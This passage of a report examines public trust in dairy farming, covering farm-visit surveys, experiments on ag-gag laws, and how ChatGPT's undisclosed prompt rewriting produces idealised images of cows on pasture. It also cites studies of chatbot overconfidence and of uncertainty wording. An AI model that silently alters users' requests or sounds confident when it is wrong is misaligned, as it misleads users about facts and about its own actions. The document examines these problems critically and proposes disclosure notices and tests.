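The last part of the prediction is the least certain. *What Difference Does a Visit Make?* (Ventura, von Keyserlingk and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 50 people before and after they toured a dairy farm with about 500 cattle at the University of British Columbia. Von Keyserlingk also worked on the farm image study. The visitors were on a cycling tour organised by Slow Food, a movement concerned with how people produce food, and none worked in dairy farming. The cows were indoors that day.

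The table shows how many visitors believed dairy cows have a good life. "Mixed" means a visitor mentioned both good and bad points afterwards.

| Before the visit | Confident afterwards | Mixed afterwards | Not confident afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (21) | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Neutral or unsure (15) | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Not confident (14) | 4 | 7 | 3 |

After the tour, opinions had worsened for 16 visitors, improved for 12 and stayed about the same for 22. The 21 who arrived confident most resemble people who have believed a pastoral picture, and 12 of them became less positive. But 11 of the 14 sceptics became more positive. Some of this movement towards the middle may come from the method, because visitors chose a rating before the tour but wrote comments after it, and anyone whose comments were both good and bad counted as mixed.

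The lack of pasture disappointed many visitors, but 30 of the 50 already knew before the tour that farms in British Columbia don't have to give cows access to pasture. The bigger surprise was that farmers separate calves from their mothers on the day of birth. Only 13 people had known this, and 23 corrected their answer after the tour.

Nobody thought the staff treated individual animals badly, and many praised the staff. People can evidently object to how a farm houses its cows and still respect its staff. Ventura and colleagues asked about the cows' lives, not trust in farmers, so even the 16 visitors whose opinions worsened may not have trusted farmers any less.

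Farm open days in Michigan produced much more favourable results. Michigan State University Extension's *Consumers give 95 percent approval of dairy housing and animal care* describes 1,500 exit surveys from 2010 and 2011 in which visitors' impressions of dairy housing greatly improved. The extension service ran both the events and the surveys, and people who dislike dairy farming probably didn't attend. Still, seeing indoor housing doesn't always reduce approval of it.

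Concealing farming practices may damage trust more than the practices themselves. In several American states, the livestock industry has backed "ag-gag" laws, which restrict undercover filming on farms. In *Awareness of ag-gag laws erodes trust in farmers*, Robbins, Franks, von Keyserlingk and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 716 American adults to read about these laws or about an unrelated topic.

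Faunalytics' *Ag-Gag Laws And Public Trust* found that people who read about the laws, including arguments for and against them, trusted farmers less than people who read a neutral article about hay. Their average score was 0.88 points lower on a seven-point scale, the difference between slight trust and slight distrust. The effect was about the same for Republicans and Democrats and for rural and urban people. Those who read about the laws also had a lower opinion of animal welfare on farms and of farmers' care for the environment, but not of food safety.

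*Ag-gag laws reduce trust in farmers* (Hoard's Dairyman, 2016) quotes Robbins as suggesting that the intention to hide something may reduce trust more than the thing hidden. This experiment couldn't test that because it had no group that watched undercover footage instead of reading about the laws.

If concealment is the main cause, it matters whom people blame. The industry had lobbied for the ag-gag laws, whereas OpenAI designed the prompt rewriting that put ChatGPT's cows on grass. People who understood this might blame OpenAI and think no worse of farmers, though those who remembered years of milk cartons with green meadows on them might blame both. Researchers could test this by showing people pastoral AI images, telling them how most farmers keep the animals, and then naming the AI company to some and farm advertising to others as the source of the false picture. They could also record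 what participants buy in the following weeks, since none of these studies tested whether a loss of trust changes what people eat.

A recent study of images in farm communication shows that people can prefer one type of image without trusting the farmer in it more. *Real, Illustrated, or Cartooned?* (Ramsey, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) showed 492 Americans the same farmer in a crop field as a photograph, an AI-generated illustration or an AI-generated cartoon. The farmer's credibility did not differ significantly between the three versions. When asked which image they preferred to represent a farmer, 410 people (83%) chose the photograph.

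This preference is for a realistic style and doesn't show that people want an accurate picture of farming. A photograph of one of the few American dairy herds on pasture looks real but misleads viewers about the typical farm. The result is also a warning for preference tuning, because a rater's strong preference for an image may not indicate how much they trust what it shows.

### Warnings, corrections and notices

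If a chatbot's wording accurately reflected its uncertainty, people could judge its answers better before discovering an error. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. In these cases, people's confidence tracked the models' accuracy more closely, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

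Their own answers did not become more accurate, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A warning would be more useful to someone who can ask a vet or look up an official statistic.

Such warnings depend on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. A model that has learned from thousands of idealised descriptions that cows live on grass may be both confident and wrong. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes experiments in which language models tended to overestimate how well they would do on trivia questions and predictions. Adding "I may be wrong" to every answer would not help either, because it would lower trust in right and wrong answers alike, and the betting game shows that false modesty has drawbacks.

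Showing people the correct answer has stronger support. In Jones's experiments, people trusted good chatbots more than bad ones only if they had this feedback. Links to official sources could provide it in ordinary use if people open and understand them, but none of these experiments tested links. The closest evidence is Sen and Lee's web page, which corrected the false belief as well as either chatbot did. People also trusted Drew less after reading the page than after Drew corrected itself, which is reasonable if a chatbot really is unreliable about nutrition.

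Sheng and colleagues recommend that OpenAI tell people who use ChatGPT's website and app that it rewrites their prompts. No one appears to have tested how such a notice affects trust. The findings on ag-gag laws suggest that people react badly when they learn that someone tried to hide something, so a notice might damage trust less than a later exposé. But users who read that ChatGPT has "added detail" to their request would not learn that the added pasture is wrong for most American dairy farms.

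ChatGPT would inform users better if it showed them the rewritten prompt and let them generate a second image from their original words. Someone who asked for a pig farm could then see that the mud and sunshine came from the rewriting. They would still need a reference standard to know which image was accurate, because the rewritten prompt gave the better image for New Zealand's dairy farms. A test of this notice should therefore measure whether people get better at picking the accurate image, as well as whether they trust ChatGPT less.
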